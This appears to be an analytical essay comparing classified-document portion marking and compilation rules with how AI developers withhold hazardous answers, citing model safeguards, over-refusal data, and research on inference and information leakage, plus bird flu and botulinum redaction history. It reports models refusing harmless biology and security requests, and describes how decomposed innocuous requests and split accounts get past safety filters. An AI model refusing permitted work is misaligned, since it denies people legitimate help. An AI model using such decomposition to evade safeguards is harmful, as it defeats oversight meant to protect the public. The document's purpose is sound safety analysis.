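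Some of the gain in the automated helpfulness scores comes from how the scale is defined. A flat refusal gets the lowest score by definition, and adding safety advice raises the score by a point even if the response gives none of the information the user asked for. This effect matters most for malicious prompts, where the smaller model gained more than a point. The human reviewers didn't use that scale and still preferred the safe completions, so the improvement is probably real, though OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models.

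*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work on answers that are both safe and informative. It proposes a method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

In a safe completion, paragraph 4 of the Harrow fever history might become "Scientists later studied the virus in the laboratory, and their work led to the vaccine." The sentence is true and harmless, and the numbering has no gap. A government writer does something similar when preparing an unclassified version of a secret report. For many readers this kind of rewrite is better than a redaction, but they may not realise how much detail it leaves out.

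### A classifier built on official expertise

A private company can't easily write rules about nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge it would need is classified. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

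NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. According to Anthropic, they then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an innocent one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier. They tested the classifier on invented prompts so that the agency did not have to reveal secrets or the company hand over users' conversations.

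The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, so roughly 80 were harmless. That is too few to show that false positives are rare, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of 80.

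The classifier made mistakes when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless because it had more context. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

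Of these systems, this classifier comes closest to derivative classification, because Anthropic was applying decisions that government experts had made. But Anthropic introduced it to monitor misuse, and it labels whole conversations, so it does not pick out the sensitive sentence in an answer about reactors.

### What Claude and GPT restrict

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Fable 5.1, the form for general use, as having extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

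When the safeguards flag a request to Fable, the app usually sends it to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger the switch. Opus 5.5 similarly passes questions about subjects such as virology to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A question about Harrow fever might therefore get a complete answer from a less capable model, rather than an answer with one passage withheld.

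Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers who build on Claude that a refusal includes a category, such as "bio" or "cyber", and that they should discard any partial answer. But if they have set up a fallback and are showing the answer as the model writes it, a second model can continue from the partial text. A marker in the data then records where the first model stopped, which model took over and which category caused the switch.

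That marker is the closest thing to a portion marking in either company's products. It appears at a point within an answer and includes a reason, much as a classified document cites section 1.4(g). But it shows which model wrote each part rather than how sensitive that part is. The second model writes everything after the marker, including passages that the first could have written safely. Later requests in the same conversation may also go straight to the second model for about an hour.

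Some older arrangements were even coarser. For earlier Claude models, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* told developers to remove or reword the refused turn, or clear the conversation, because the refusals would otherwise continue.

OpenAI combines safe completions with checks on the finished text. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity in higher-risk uses. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the software pauses the answer while a separate program checks it, and the answer then either resumes or ends. In every conversation, a fast program also looks for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower one determines whether to block the response.

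If an answer doesn't pass a safety check, the user may receive none of it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests trying again with a narrower request that leaves out unnecessary procedural details. In effect, the company asks the user to do the portion marking by separating the safe part of the question from the rest.

OpenAI also restricts accounts. It warned on its GPT-5.6 help page that a person who made many risky-looking requests could temporarily have all their requests checked, including those on other subjects. It recommends that companies building apps on its models give each user an identifier, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole company. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI concedes that acting against accounts is "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge can help or harm.

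### Harmless requests that get blocked

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

This resembles the government's rule for databases that can't mark each result separately, which gives every result the highest level in the database. Anthropic applied the same default to one subject, biology, and, like the government, treated it as temporary. An August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, but Anthropic hasn't said how many of the remaining fallbacks involve harmless requests. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are "very likely benign", which is the opposite of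 the government's rule for doubtful cases. It still advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

Researchers complained soon after Fable's launch. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, as saying that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". A news story reproduced in Hacker News' *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* includes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz's complaint that the word "cancer" set off the biology safeguards, and a bug report about a refusal to edit a security specialist's résumé. These stories show that Fable sometimes refuses harmless requests, but not how often, because people rarely post about the requests that go through.

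Anthropic's billing rules suggest where mistaken refusals are most common. The company charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, but only in categories where it has measured few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories include biology but not cybersecurity.

OpenAI reports that in its own biology tests, GPT-6 Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the models with their safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

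SecureBio counted an answer as a refusal if it didn't substantively address the question. A test like this classifies each answer only as a refusal or not, so it can't show whether a model gave four useful paragraphs and withheld one. A test of portion marking would have to measure how much harmless text reached the user.

Security researchers lose more help than biologists under the standard settings, at least for some tasks. Defenders often need to write a working attack to show that a flaw is real before they fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks for ordinary users and 92% for users in OpenAI's trusted access programme. Some of the blocked tasks would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the gap between these figures is not a false-positive rate. But in this work the hazardous passage is often everything the user needs, and an answer without it would be little use.

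### What it would take to withhold one paragraph

A developer could build a passage filter from existing parts. The software would hold each paragraph until the model finished it, run a classifier on it and the question, and either release it or replace it with a notice. If paragraphs average 100 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the reader would wait about two seconds for each paragraph, plus the classifier's running time. A mistaken flag would withhold one paragraph instead of the whole answer.

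The software would also have to remove the withheld paragraph from the text that the model continues from. Otherwise paragraph 5 might begin "Using this method, the team produced a vaccine" and reveal part of what the filter had just removed. Rathi and Radford faced the same choice between masking a token and replacing it. A model that continues from the notice alone can't refer back to the missing details, but it might write them again from what it learned in training, so the filter would have to keep checking.

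None of this looks difficult compared with what the companies have already built. The harder problems come from how an answer differs from a memo.

### How an answer differs from a memo

The writer of the Cape Morrow memo knows where each fact came from and can look it up in the classification guide. By contrast, a program labels a model's answer by applying general rules to the conversation alone, and no person takes responsibility for the result. Anthropic's refusals include a category, but according to its documentation, harmless work can trigger most of the categories.

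A model may also never have written the text it withholds. When someone challenges the (S) on paragraph 3 of the memo, a reviewer can read the paragraph and decide whether it deserves protection. If a classifier stops the Harrow fever history halfway through paragraph 4, the reviewer has only half a paragraph to read, and after a safe completion there is no withheld text at all. A developer could put the question to an unguarded copy of the model, as Sharma and colleagues did to judge how much detail their safeguards had withheld, but the copy might write something different each time. A reviewer can decide whether the rule was sensible for that kind of question, but can't always tell whether the missing paragraph would have been dangerous.

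Paragraph 3 also stays secret however often people ask to see it, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to every request. Suppose a filter misses a hazardous paragraph 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent, so the exact figure doesn't mean much, but the risk clearly grows with repetition. Developers therefore have good reason to restrict accounts and conversations as well as answers, even if they could mark passages perfectly. A user might also split one question into several that look harmless, and checking each passage on its own would not catch this.

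Finally, a notice shows the reader where to look. Anyone who sees that a paragraph on laboratory work was withheld learns that such work exists and that the developer thinks it is dangerous. Sometimes the notice also reveals the answer. If a user asks whether the radar at Cape Morrow has a blind spot and gets a notice, but gets a plain "no" about another station, the user can infer that the Cape Morrow radar has one. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold both answers, which means restricting by question and losing some of the precision of marking passages.

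Hiding the gap causes other problems, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Fable 5 originally had invisible safeguards against requests to help develop rival AI models. After protests, the company made them visible, apologised and called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced Anthropic's explanation for that choice, which was that users can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be more robust, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause few false positives. The fuller copy in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* adds that the change would mean more false positives while Anthropic improved its classifiers.

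The government accepts a similar drawback when it releases a memo with numbered paragraphs missing. A reader who can see the gap can ask for the paragraph, appeal, or at least know that the memo is incomplete. The drawback is greater for an AI company because the reader can immediately ask the model about the gap.

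## What if harmless passages add up to a hazardous whole?

Labelling passages one at a time fails when the hazard comes from their combination, because each passage is judged harmless and the reader gets them all. The government has a rule for such cases, called classification by compilation, under which the portions keep their markings but the document as a whole is classified. Language models make the problem harder. In experiments, models have inferred facts that no single training document contained, and several permitted answers have together revealed a forbidden one. The best reply is that some hazards depend on a few details that are hard to work out, and a developer can withhold those details wherever they appear.

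### The rule for compilations

Suppose the Cape Morrow station issues two unclassified notices. One tells the kitchen staff that the town will cut the mains power on the night of March 9. The other tells the mechanics that the backup generator will be away for servicing from March 7 to March 12. Each notice is harmless on its own, since the station can run on either supply. But anyone who reads both knows that the station will have no power on the night of March 9.

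Section 1.7(e) of the 2009 executive order lets an official classify a compilation like this if the combined items reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. Here the association is the overlap between the two dates. The same conditions appear in a regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *Compilation*.

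The Information Security Oversight Office's regulation explains how to mark the result. Each portion keeps its (U), and the overall marking shows the level of the combination. The document must also explain when the portions form a classified compilation and when they don't, as in this fictional example:

> **SECRET**
>
> 1. (U) The town will cut the station's mains power on the night of March 9.
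>
> 2. (U) The backup generator will be away for servicing from March 7 to March 12.
>
> 3. (U) Paragraphs 1 and 2 are unclassified when separate and Secret when together.
>
> **SECRET**

Without paragraph 3, the portion markings would mislead people. One clerk could properly copy paragraph 1 into a notice for the kitchen, another could properly copy paragraph 2 into a notice for the workshop, and both notices might end up on the same board. Each marking describes only its own passage, but this hazard depends on what else the reader has seen.

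Someone also has to notice the combination. If a classification guide already covers it, any trained writer can apply the marking. If the combination reveals something new, the writer must refer it to an official with original classification authority.

### A dispute among classifiers

Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, disputed the rule in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991). He argued that a compilation of truly unclassified items should stay unclassified unless the compiler has added something, such as an expert's judgement about which items are reliable. In his view, classifying the compilation costs money and protects nothing, because an adversary who can get each item separately can put them together without help.

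Quist's alternative is the "keystone" principle, which the Energy Department applied to nuclear weapons information. It forbids dividing a secret so finely that every piece, including its context, is unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into a jigsaw puzzle, at least one key piece must stay secret so that nobody can complete the picture. At Cape Morrow, the station would classify the generator's servicing dates from the start and leave the town's power cut unclassified.

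Quist's weaker supporting argument is that an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so any number of them together still do none. This assumes that the damage from separate items adds up, and the two notices show that it may not. Quist would answer that one of the notices was never really harmless, but that would mean nobody can label a passage without considering everything a reader might combine it with.

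According to Quist, one reason the Energy Department did not mark individual paragraphs in documents containing Restricted Data was that a paragraph's classification depends on the other paragraphs. The Defense Department did mark paragraphs, and Quist wondered whether it needed the compilation rule to correct the resulting errors. Quist admitted that this explanation was oversimplified.

Sometimes information becomes secret only when enough of it is collected, and no single piece is the key one. Quist cites a 1982 puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, which leaves unclear how to treat the locations of 23 or 499. For a similar question, Quist considered a points system that assigned 1 point of damage to a Confidential item and 100 to a Secret one, so that 100 different Confidential items would together become Secret.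 But an employee cleared only for Confidential could read one report with 60 items and another with 50, and would then know Secret information without anyone having broken a rule. Quist recommended against adopting the system.

### The mosaic argument

Government lawyers use similar reasoning when people request records under the Freedom of Information Act. They argue that a trivial-looking record could help a foreign intelligence service complete a larger picture, or mosaic. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), which Quist quotes, a federal appeals court compared intelligence work to assembling "bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information".

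Courts have accepted this argument in some difficult cases. In one, a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. The Army's own regulation said that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. A district court ordered the ratings released, pointing out that different people could request them one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have spotted such an attempt early and refused. In 1982 an appeals court agreed that the full set was classified. By then the Army had changed its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential, in line with the keystone principle.

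In another case, the National Security Council withheld a list of its study titles, including the unclassified ones. The titles were in date order, and officials said the sequence would show foreign analysts what had worried the White House and when. The court agreed in 1978, but left the requester free to ask for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Marking each title separately could not have identified the sensitive information, because it was in the order of the list.

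Judges rarely demand much proof that disclosure would cause harm. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act notes that courts expect any prediction of harm to be partly speculative. It cites a 2017 decision that let the department withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal research service, because together they could reveal something that was not evident from any single printout.

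David Pozen criticized the argument in detail in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, Pozen considered the theory "essentially valid" but found that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse. An agency can claim that almost any page might complete a picture only the agency can see, and a judge has no way to check. Pozen wanted courts to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly distinguishes the theory as an uncontroversial fact about the world from its usual role as an argument.

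Outsiders have also struggled to learn how agencies use the theory. A request for the FBI's records on mosaic theory led to *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019). In that case, Judge Williams recounted that the FBI's director had written in a 1982 article about a test the bureau ran called "Operation Mosaic". According to Justia's summary, the appeals court found that the FBI had not properly explained why it treated some files as irrelevant or how it knew that others no longer existed.

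An AI developer could misuse the argument in the same way, by claiming that any paragraph about sheep viruses might help someone put together something hazardous. The compilation rule, as written, is stricter because an official has to identify the relationship that the combination reveals. A developer who withholds a harmless passage could likewise record which other passages make it dangerous.

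### Secrets that follow from a database

Computer scientists call a version of this the inference problem. Suppose a database has a separate label for each figure about a supply flight to Cape Morrow:

| Entry | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole load | 9 tonnes | (U) |
| Food | 3 tonnes | (U) |
| Spare parts | 2 tonnes | (U) |
| Radar equipment | Withheld | (S) |

A user with no clearance can ask for the first three figures and work out the secret one by subtraction (9 − 3 − 2 = 4 tonnes), even though the database enforces every label.

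One remedy is to raise a label, for example by making the total Secret. The people who load the aircraft then need a clearance or have to work without the total. Designers also have to find every combination that reveals something sensitive. Even a table with 20 entries has more than a million possible groups of two or more.

Another remedy is to limit queries. The database records what each user has asked and refuses any request that would complete the hazardous whole. But a cook who happens to ask about food last is then refused an answer to a harmless question. Two users can also get around the limit by each asking for part of the data and combining the answers, and a careful user can infer from a refusal which figure matters.

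Some databases give uncleared users a cover value instead. If the database showed a total of 7 tonnes, the subtraction would give the wrong figure for the radar equipment, 2 tonnes. But a pilot who relied on the false total could overload the aircraft, and staff would have to keep that total consistent with fuel bills and every other record. A chatbot that gave cover values would be lying to its users.

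*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) compares the problem with the history of data privacy. Organisations once removed names from data before sharing it, but others could still identify individuals from unusual combinations of the remaining details. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random error so that no one person's data changes the published results much. This error has little effect on an average over 100,000 patients, but it is much harder to see how to add it to a written explanation, such as one on treating a sick sheep.

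### Four harmless passages and sixteen answers

A small sum shows how quickly harmless passages can add up. Suppose an agency has 16 radar stations, and the secret is which one houses a listening post. At first all 16 are equally likely. A reader then comes across four permitted passages about the station with the listening post, and each rules out half of the stations that are left:

| After reading that the station | Stations left |
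|---|---|
| is on the northern coast | 8 |
| has its own airstrip | 4 |
| opened after 1980 | 2 |
| employs more than 30 people | 1 |

No passage names the station, and anyone who read only one would still have eight stations to choose from. Each passage halves the number of candidates, so picking out one station from 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 passages. Ten such passages would pick out one answer from about 1,000, and 20 would pick out one from about a million. Real passages usually narrow the choices less because they overlap. If every station on the northern coast had an airstrip, for example, the second passage would add nothing.

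If the agency withholds one of the four passages, two stations still fit the other three, so a reader has an even chance of guessing the right one. And if ten documents mention the airstrip, the agency has to withhold that detail from all ten.

### Hints left in the training text

A developer who removes a hazardous fact from a training corpus, whether by removing whole documents or individual tokens, has the same difficulty if hints about that fact remain elsewhere in the corpus. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine such hints. They gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337", then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 short statements about each one. A typical statement gave the distance from City 50337 to a known city, such as 16,900 km to Sydney.

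The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, the distances contained deliberate errors, and none of the statements gave the location of City 50337. On a map, one distance leaves a circle of possible places, a second usually leaves two points, and a third usually shows which is right. But the model saw the statements as separate training examples and never had to name the city during training. Without writing out any reasoning, it later named the city correctly 56% of the time on average and chose the correct local food 57% of the time when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

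In another task, the models saw only single flips, from coins that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two kinds of coin apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could still use the probabilities a model gave to tell which kind it had trained on, for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

The ability was unreliable. The models struggled with more complicated mathematical functions, and they did poorly, though better than chance, at identifying two unnamed functions mixed together in the training examples. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, since it would take much more complex reasoning. But GPT-4, which dates from 2023, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Today's models are far more capable, so that assessment may be out of date.

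The experiment was easier than real life in some ways. The training statements were short, numerous and all on one subject, while real hints about a weapon would be scattered among billions of irrelevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed no sign of having rebuilt their missing knowledge of hazardous biology. But those models were small, and a stronger one might rebuild it, especially if it could reason step by step before answering.

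Dangerous combinations may also be hard to find in advance. A developer could show a model a batch of documents and ask what it can infer from them, but this check could underestimate what the model would learn from training on the same text. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements in GPT-3.5's prompt, again without letting it write out its reasoning, it did worse than after training on them. GPT-4 did better with statements in a prompt in early trials, so the check may work better with current models.

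### Measuring what safe answers leak

The same problem arises after training, because people can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Glukhov and colleagues argue that developers should measure how much closer a set of answers brings someone to a forbidden answer, rather than test whether any single answer is forbidden.

Their measure, impermissible information leakage, uses two probabilities. One is the probability that the person gives to the correct forbidden answer before talking to the model, and the other is the probability afterwards:

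leakage = p(after) × log [p(after) / p(before)]

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the answer has become. Multiplying by p(after) gives more weight to cases where the person ends up nearly certain. Without this weighting, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, although only the second leaves the person with a usable answer.

For the 16 stations, using logarithms to base 2, the measure gives:

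| Passages read | Probability of the right station | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 → 1/8 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1/16 → 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/16 → 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 → 1 | 4 |

Each of these passages would score 0.125 alone, so a filter that scored them separately might release them all. Together they score 4, which is 32 times the score of a single passage.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions related to biological and chemical weapons. On the biology questions, answers to innocuous-looking requests leaked about twice as much information as a standard jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. A typical attempt involved six exchanges, and the safety filter flagged on average at most about one exchange in every three attempts. The results for chemistry were less clear. Because answering multiple-choice questions correctly is also far short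 of building a weapon, the study is better evidence about the filters than about the danger.

### Why limiting leakage costs so much

The researchers also define a safeguard that would guarantee a limit on leakage. An information censorship mechanism, as they call it, keeps expected leakage below a chosen limit, ε, even for the worst possible question. Over k questions, expected leakage is then at most k × ε plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. They note that this term can be zero in favourable conditions, but the station example suggests a developer shouldn't assume it will be.

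One safeguard that meets the limit is to withhold answers at random. The model's real answer gets through with probability t, and otherwise the user receives a blank. The largest safe value is:

t = ε / (the most that one uncensored answer could leak)

If this comes to more than 1, no answer needs withholding. Suppose the worst answer would name the station outright and leak 4, and the agency will tolerate 0.4. Then t is 0.1, and nine answers in ten are blank. To stay within 0.4 over 20 questions, the agency must limit each question to 0.02, even ignoring the extra term. Then t falls to 0.005, and only one answer in 200 is released.

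Harmless users lose just as much, because the safeguard can't tell them from anyone else. With t at 0.1, the model is a tenth as useful to them on any question the safeguard covers. More generally, Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any safeguard of this kind, roughly speaking, a harmless user can learn a lot only if the question is far from the forbidden subject or the answer would make an attacker more confident of something permitted. A vaccine researcher could therefore lose much more than someone asking about bread.

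No company would sell a chatbot that left 199 in 200 answers blank, but the calculation shows how much a developer gives up by demanding a guarantee against the worst possible questioner. To keep the product usable, the developer has to accept some leakage or find out more about who is asking.

### Watching the whole conversation

A developer can learn more by monitoring each user across conversations, much as a database limits queries. Glukhov and colleagues' bound applies to a safeguard that cannot see earlier conversations. A developer who links a user's conversations could, in principle, let the model answer freely until the combined answers approached something dangerous.

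The drawbacks are also the same as those of query limits. The district court's point about the Army ratings applies here, since several people can each ask for a part, or one person can split the questions among several accounts. They can also put some of the questions to another company's model. A veterinary student might ask all the same questions as an attacker over a term. The developer also has to store everyone's conversations to look for the pattern. Anthropic's tool for jointly summarising nuclear-related conversations looked only at those already flagged, so pieces that each look harmless might never reach it.

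The task is easier within a single conversation. An output classifier that reads the whole answer can detect that paragraph 5 completes a hazard begun in paragraph 2. A developer could therefore judge the entire conversation but withhold only the paragraph that completes the hazard.

### Marking the combinations

One way to apply the compilation rule is to label dangerous combinations directly, as paragraph 3 of the example memo does. This works for two notices about a radar station, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the text. A 40-paragraph article has 780 pairs of paragraphs and 9,880 groups of three. A corpus of a million paragraphs has about 500 billion pairs, and in most of them the two paragraphs come from different documents by different writers.

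Nobody could check every combination of passages, so experts would have to start from the hazard and list the combinations they already know about. The list would be hazardous, because it would tell a reader which harmless facts to put together. It would also miss any combination that nobody had thought of. Faster labelling could make the problem worse. Lawrence reported that the Pentagon's AI classification system may accelerate an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary pieces together sensitive information from separately declassified data.

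### Withholding the key detail

The keystone principle makes much of this work unnecessary for hazards that depend on a few critical details. If every way of causing the harm requires one detail, a developer can withhold that detail everywhere and leave the other passages unrestricted, however people combine them.

This protects the secret better when there are more alternatives and each takes longer to test. In the station example, the missing passage leaves two candidates, and a spy can visit both. Suppose instead that the missing detail is a laboratory setting with 1,000 plausible values, each of which takes a week to test. Testing them all one after another would take about 19 years, and finding the right one would take nearly ten on average. A reader with all the other passages would still be far from success, unless a model or a clever experiment could narrow the range.

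Quist's standard for choosing the key piece requires the classifier to assume that the reader is highly qualified in the field and already knows everything related that is unclassified. An AI developer could apply a similar standard by removing a detail, giving a very capable model the rest of the text, and seeing whether it could fill the gap. The detail would qualify only if the model couldn't. A number that took long experiments to obtain might qualify, but a step that follows from textbook chemistry would not. The developer would need to repeat the test as models improved.

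The detail must also be unavailable from sources the developer doesn't control. If it is already in a library or another company's model, withholding it mostly inconveniences honest users. Some hazards also don't depend on any single detail. With the 500 missile silos, for example, the danger grows a little with each location revealed. The Atomic Energy Commission faced this problem in 1959 with production and shipping records that were trivial individually but together revealed important totals. It told classifiers to protect enough of the records that nobody could assemble a revealing number of them.

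In the livestock virus article, the two paragraphs on defeating the vaccines would be worth withholding if they reported results that nobody could work out from the other 38. Removing them would achieve little if they only spelled out what any virologist would conclude from the rest.

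## What happened when scientists withheld only the dangerous passages?

At least twice, scientists have tried to publish biology papers without their most dangerous details. In 2012 two journals published bird flu papers in full after the US government failed to find a way to share the sensitive parts with only the researchers who needed them. In 2013 a research team withheld a toxin's gene sequence, but later tests suggested that the toxin was less of a threat than it had seemed. A 2026 proposal would restrict dangerous biological data before anyone can train an AI model on it. Leaving such data out weakens a model, but in one recent test, retraining on the missing data restored the lost abilities for less than $80.

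### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Two research groups had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*.

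The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to read both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the papers to say more about the health benefits of the research and the safety precautions. The recommendation was similar to portion marking a document, with the findings marked unclassified (U) and the methods marked at a higher level.

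The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board's explanation. The recommendation was unanimous, and the members called it unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought the details could help a person, an organisation or a government make a similar virus for harmful purposes, and that this risk outweighed the benefits of full publication. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, by Butler and Ledford, reports a further fear that more laboratories would start working on the viruses and one of them would have an accident. Checking readers for bad intentions would do little to prevent this, because laboratories with good intentions can also have accidents.

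The board could only advise. According to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, the researchers who had written for *Science* disagreed with the recommendation but sent in a revised version anyway. The editors of both journals would consider leaving out the data only if flu researchers and the people who monitor outbreaks had some way to get it, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The plan therefore depended on a system of trusted access that did not exist yet.

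### Who would get the missing details?

The government started to design a system for sharing the withheld passages. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including some from countries where H5N1 was circulating, and let them read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They had to consider who would qualify to receive the missing passages, which organisation would decide, how to send them, and whether they would stay secret once laboratories around the world had copies.

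The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Any redaction system would need international agreement on security, access, governance and legal liability, and it would have to fit many countries' laws. That could not happen quickly, and health agencies wanted the results soon. The group still thought the world might need such a system later.

Another objection from some participants was that the researchers had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing without much trouble. If that is right, redaction would have kept the details from health laboratories that followed the rules but not from a skilled attacker. The details would also fail Quist's test for a key piece, which assumes an expert reader. But nobody seems to have checked the claim by asking independent virologists to fill the gaps in the redacted papers, and the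 group in Geneva included people directly involved in the work.

The redacted papers would still have carried a warning that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which scientists had doubted until then. But the passages the board wanted to remove held much of the health benefit, because laboratories that test samples from birds need to know which mutations to look for.

### The board changes its mind

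The board met again at the end of March to read revised versions. Fouchier's group had clarified that the altered virus killed only ferrets that researchers had infected directly, not those that caught it through the air. New evidence from the field made the mutations look more useful for monitoring outbreaks. Security officials gave a classified briefing. The board also asked about the access system, and officials said they were still looking for one.

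This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. The health secretary accepted the advice in April, and the papers appeared in *Nature* in May and *Science* in June. The blog emptywheel noted that *Science* let people read its paper without a subscription.

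NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides of the split vote. The majority thought the revised paper would not help anyone cause harm in the near term. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding health information and become less willing to cooperate on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the health benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and the published mutations could distract people from the ones that mattered.

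All 18 voters had read the same paper and heard the same briefings. If we pick two of them at random, the chance that they disagreed is:

(12 × 6) / 153 ≈ 0.47

Of the 153 possible pairs of board members, 72 disagreed, so two members chosen at random would agree about 53% of the time, only slightly more often than by coin toss. Portion marking depends on specialists labeling the same passage the same way. The case reached the board because it was hard, so this figure is weak evidence about how consistently specialists would label ordinary paragraphs. It is more relevant to a developer's most dangerous passages, which would also be hard cases.

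The board did not give up on withholding passages. It said that Fouchier's paper should still exclude any further information that would let someone build a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. In November 2012 it suggested four signs that a flu study might need restricting:

- the research produces a strain that could do substantial harm
- the harm could come soon
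- vaccines, drugs and other defences are inadequate
- someone could misuse the results with little extra information and readily available skills and equipment

This standard is more specific than "hazardous", but the board admitted that each sign requires judgement and left open whether a study must show all four. It described its own decisions as "informed but subjective judgments".

The attempt to redact the papers only delayed them. Flu researchers outside the process got the full details at the same time as everyone else, about six months after the December recommendation.

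### The botulinum gene

Botulinum toxin is on American and international lists of dangerous agents. In 2013 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of the toxin, found in a sick infant, that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Scientists normally put the sequence of a new gene in a public database. Because this sequence could make the toxin easier to obtain, the researchers asked the journal to let them publish without releasing it, and the journal agreed. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* says the decision may also have increased risk.

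This redaction was much cleaner than the one planned for the flu papers. A gene sequence is a single item, so an editor can remove it without touching the surrounding text. Readers also can't guess a sequence from a general description, as a virologist might guess a standard method, although anyone who had the bacterium could sequence the gene themselves. Doctors could still learn from the papers that the toxin existed. But the sequence was also evidence for the claim that the toxin was new, so withholding it left other laboratories with less evidence to check.

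According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field, later studies found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that existing antitoxins do neutralise it, though much less efficiently than they do the familiar types. Scientists renamed it to reflect this. The original team had not been careless. Their toxin had passed the standard test for a new type, and its weak response to antitoxins justified some of the concern. Still, they had judged the hazard themselves, with the journal's approval, and had overestimated it.

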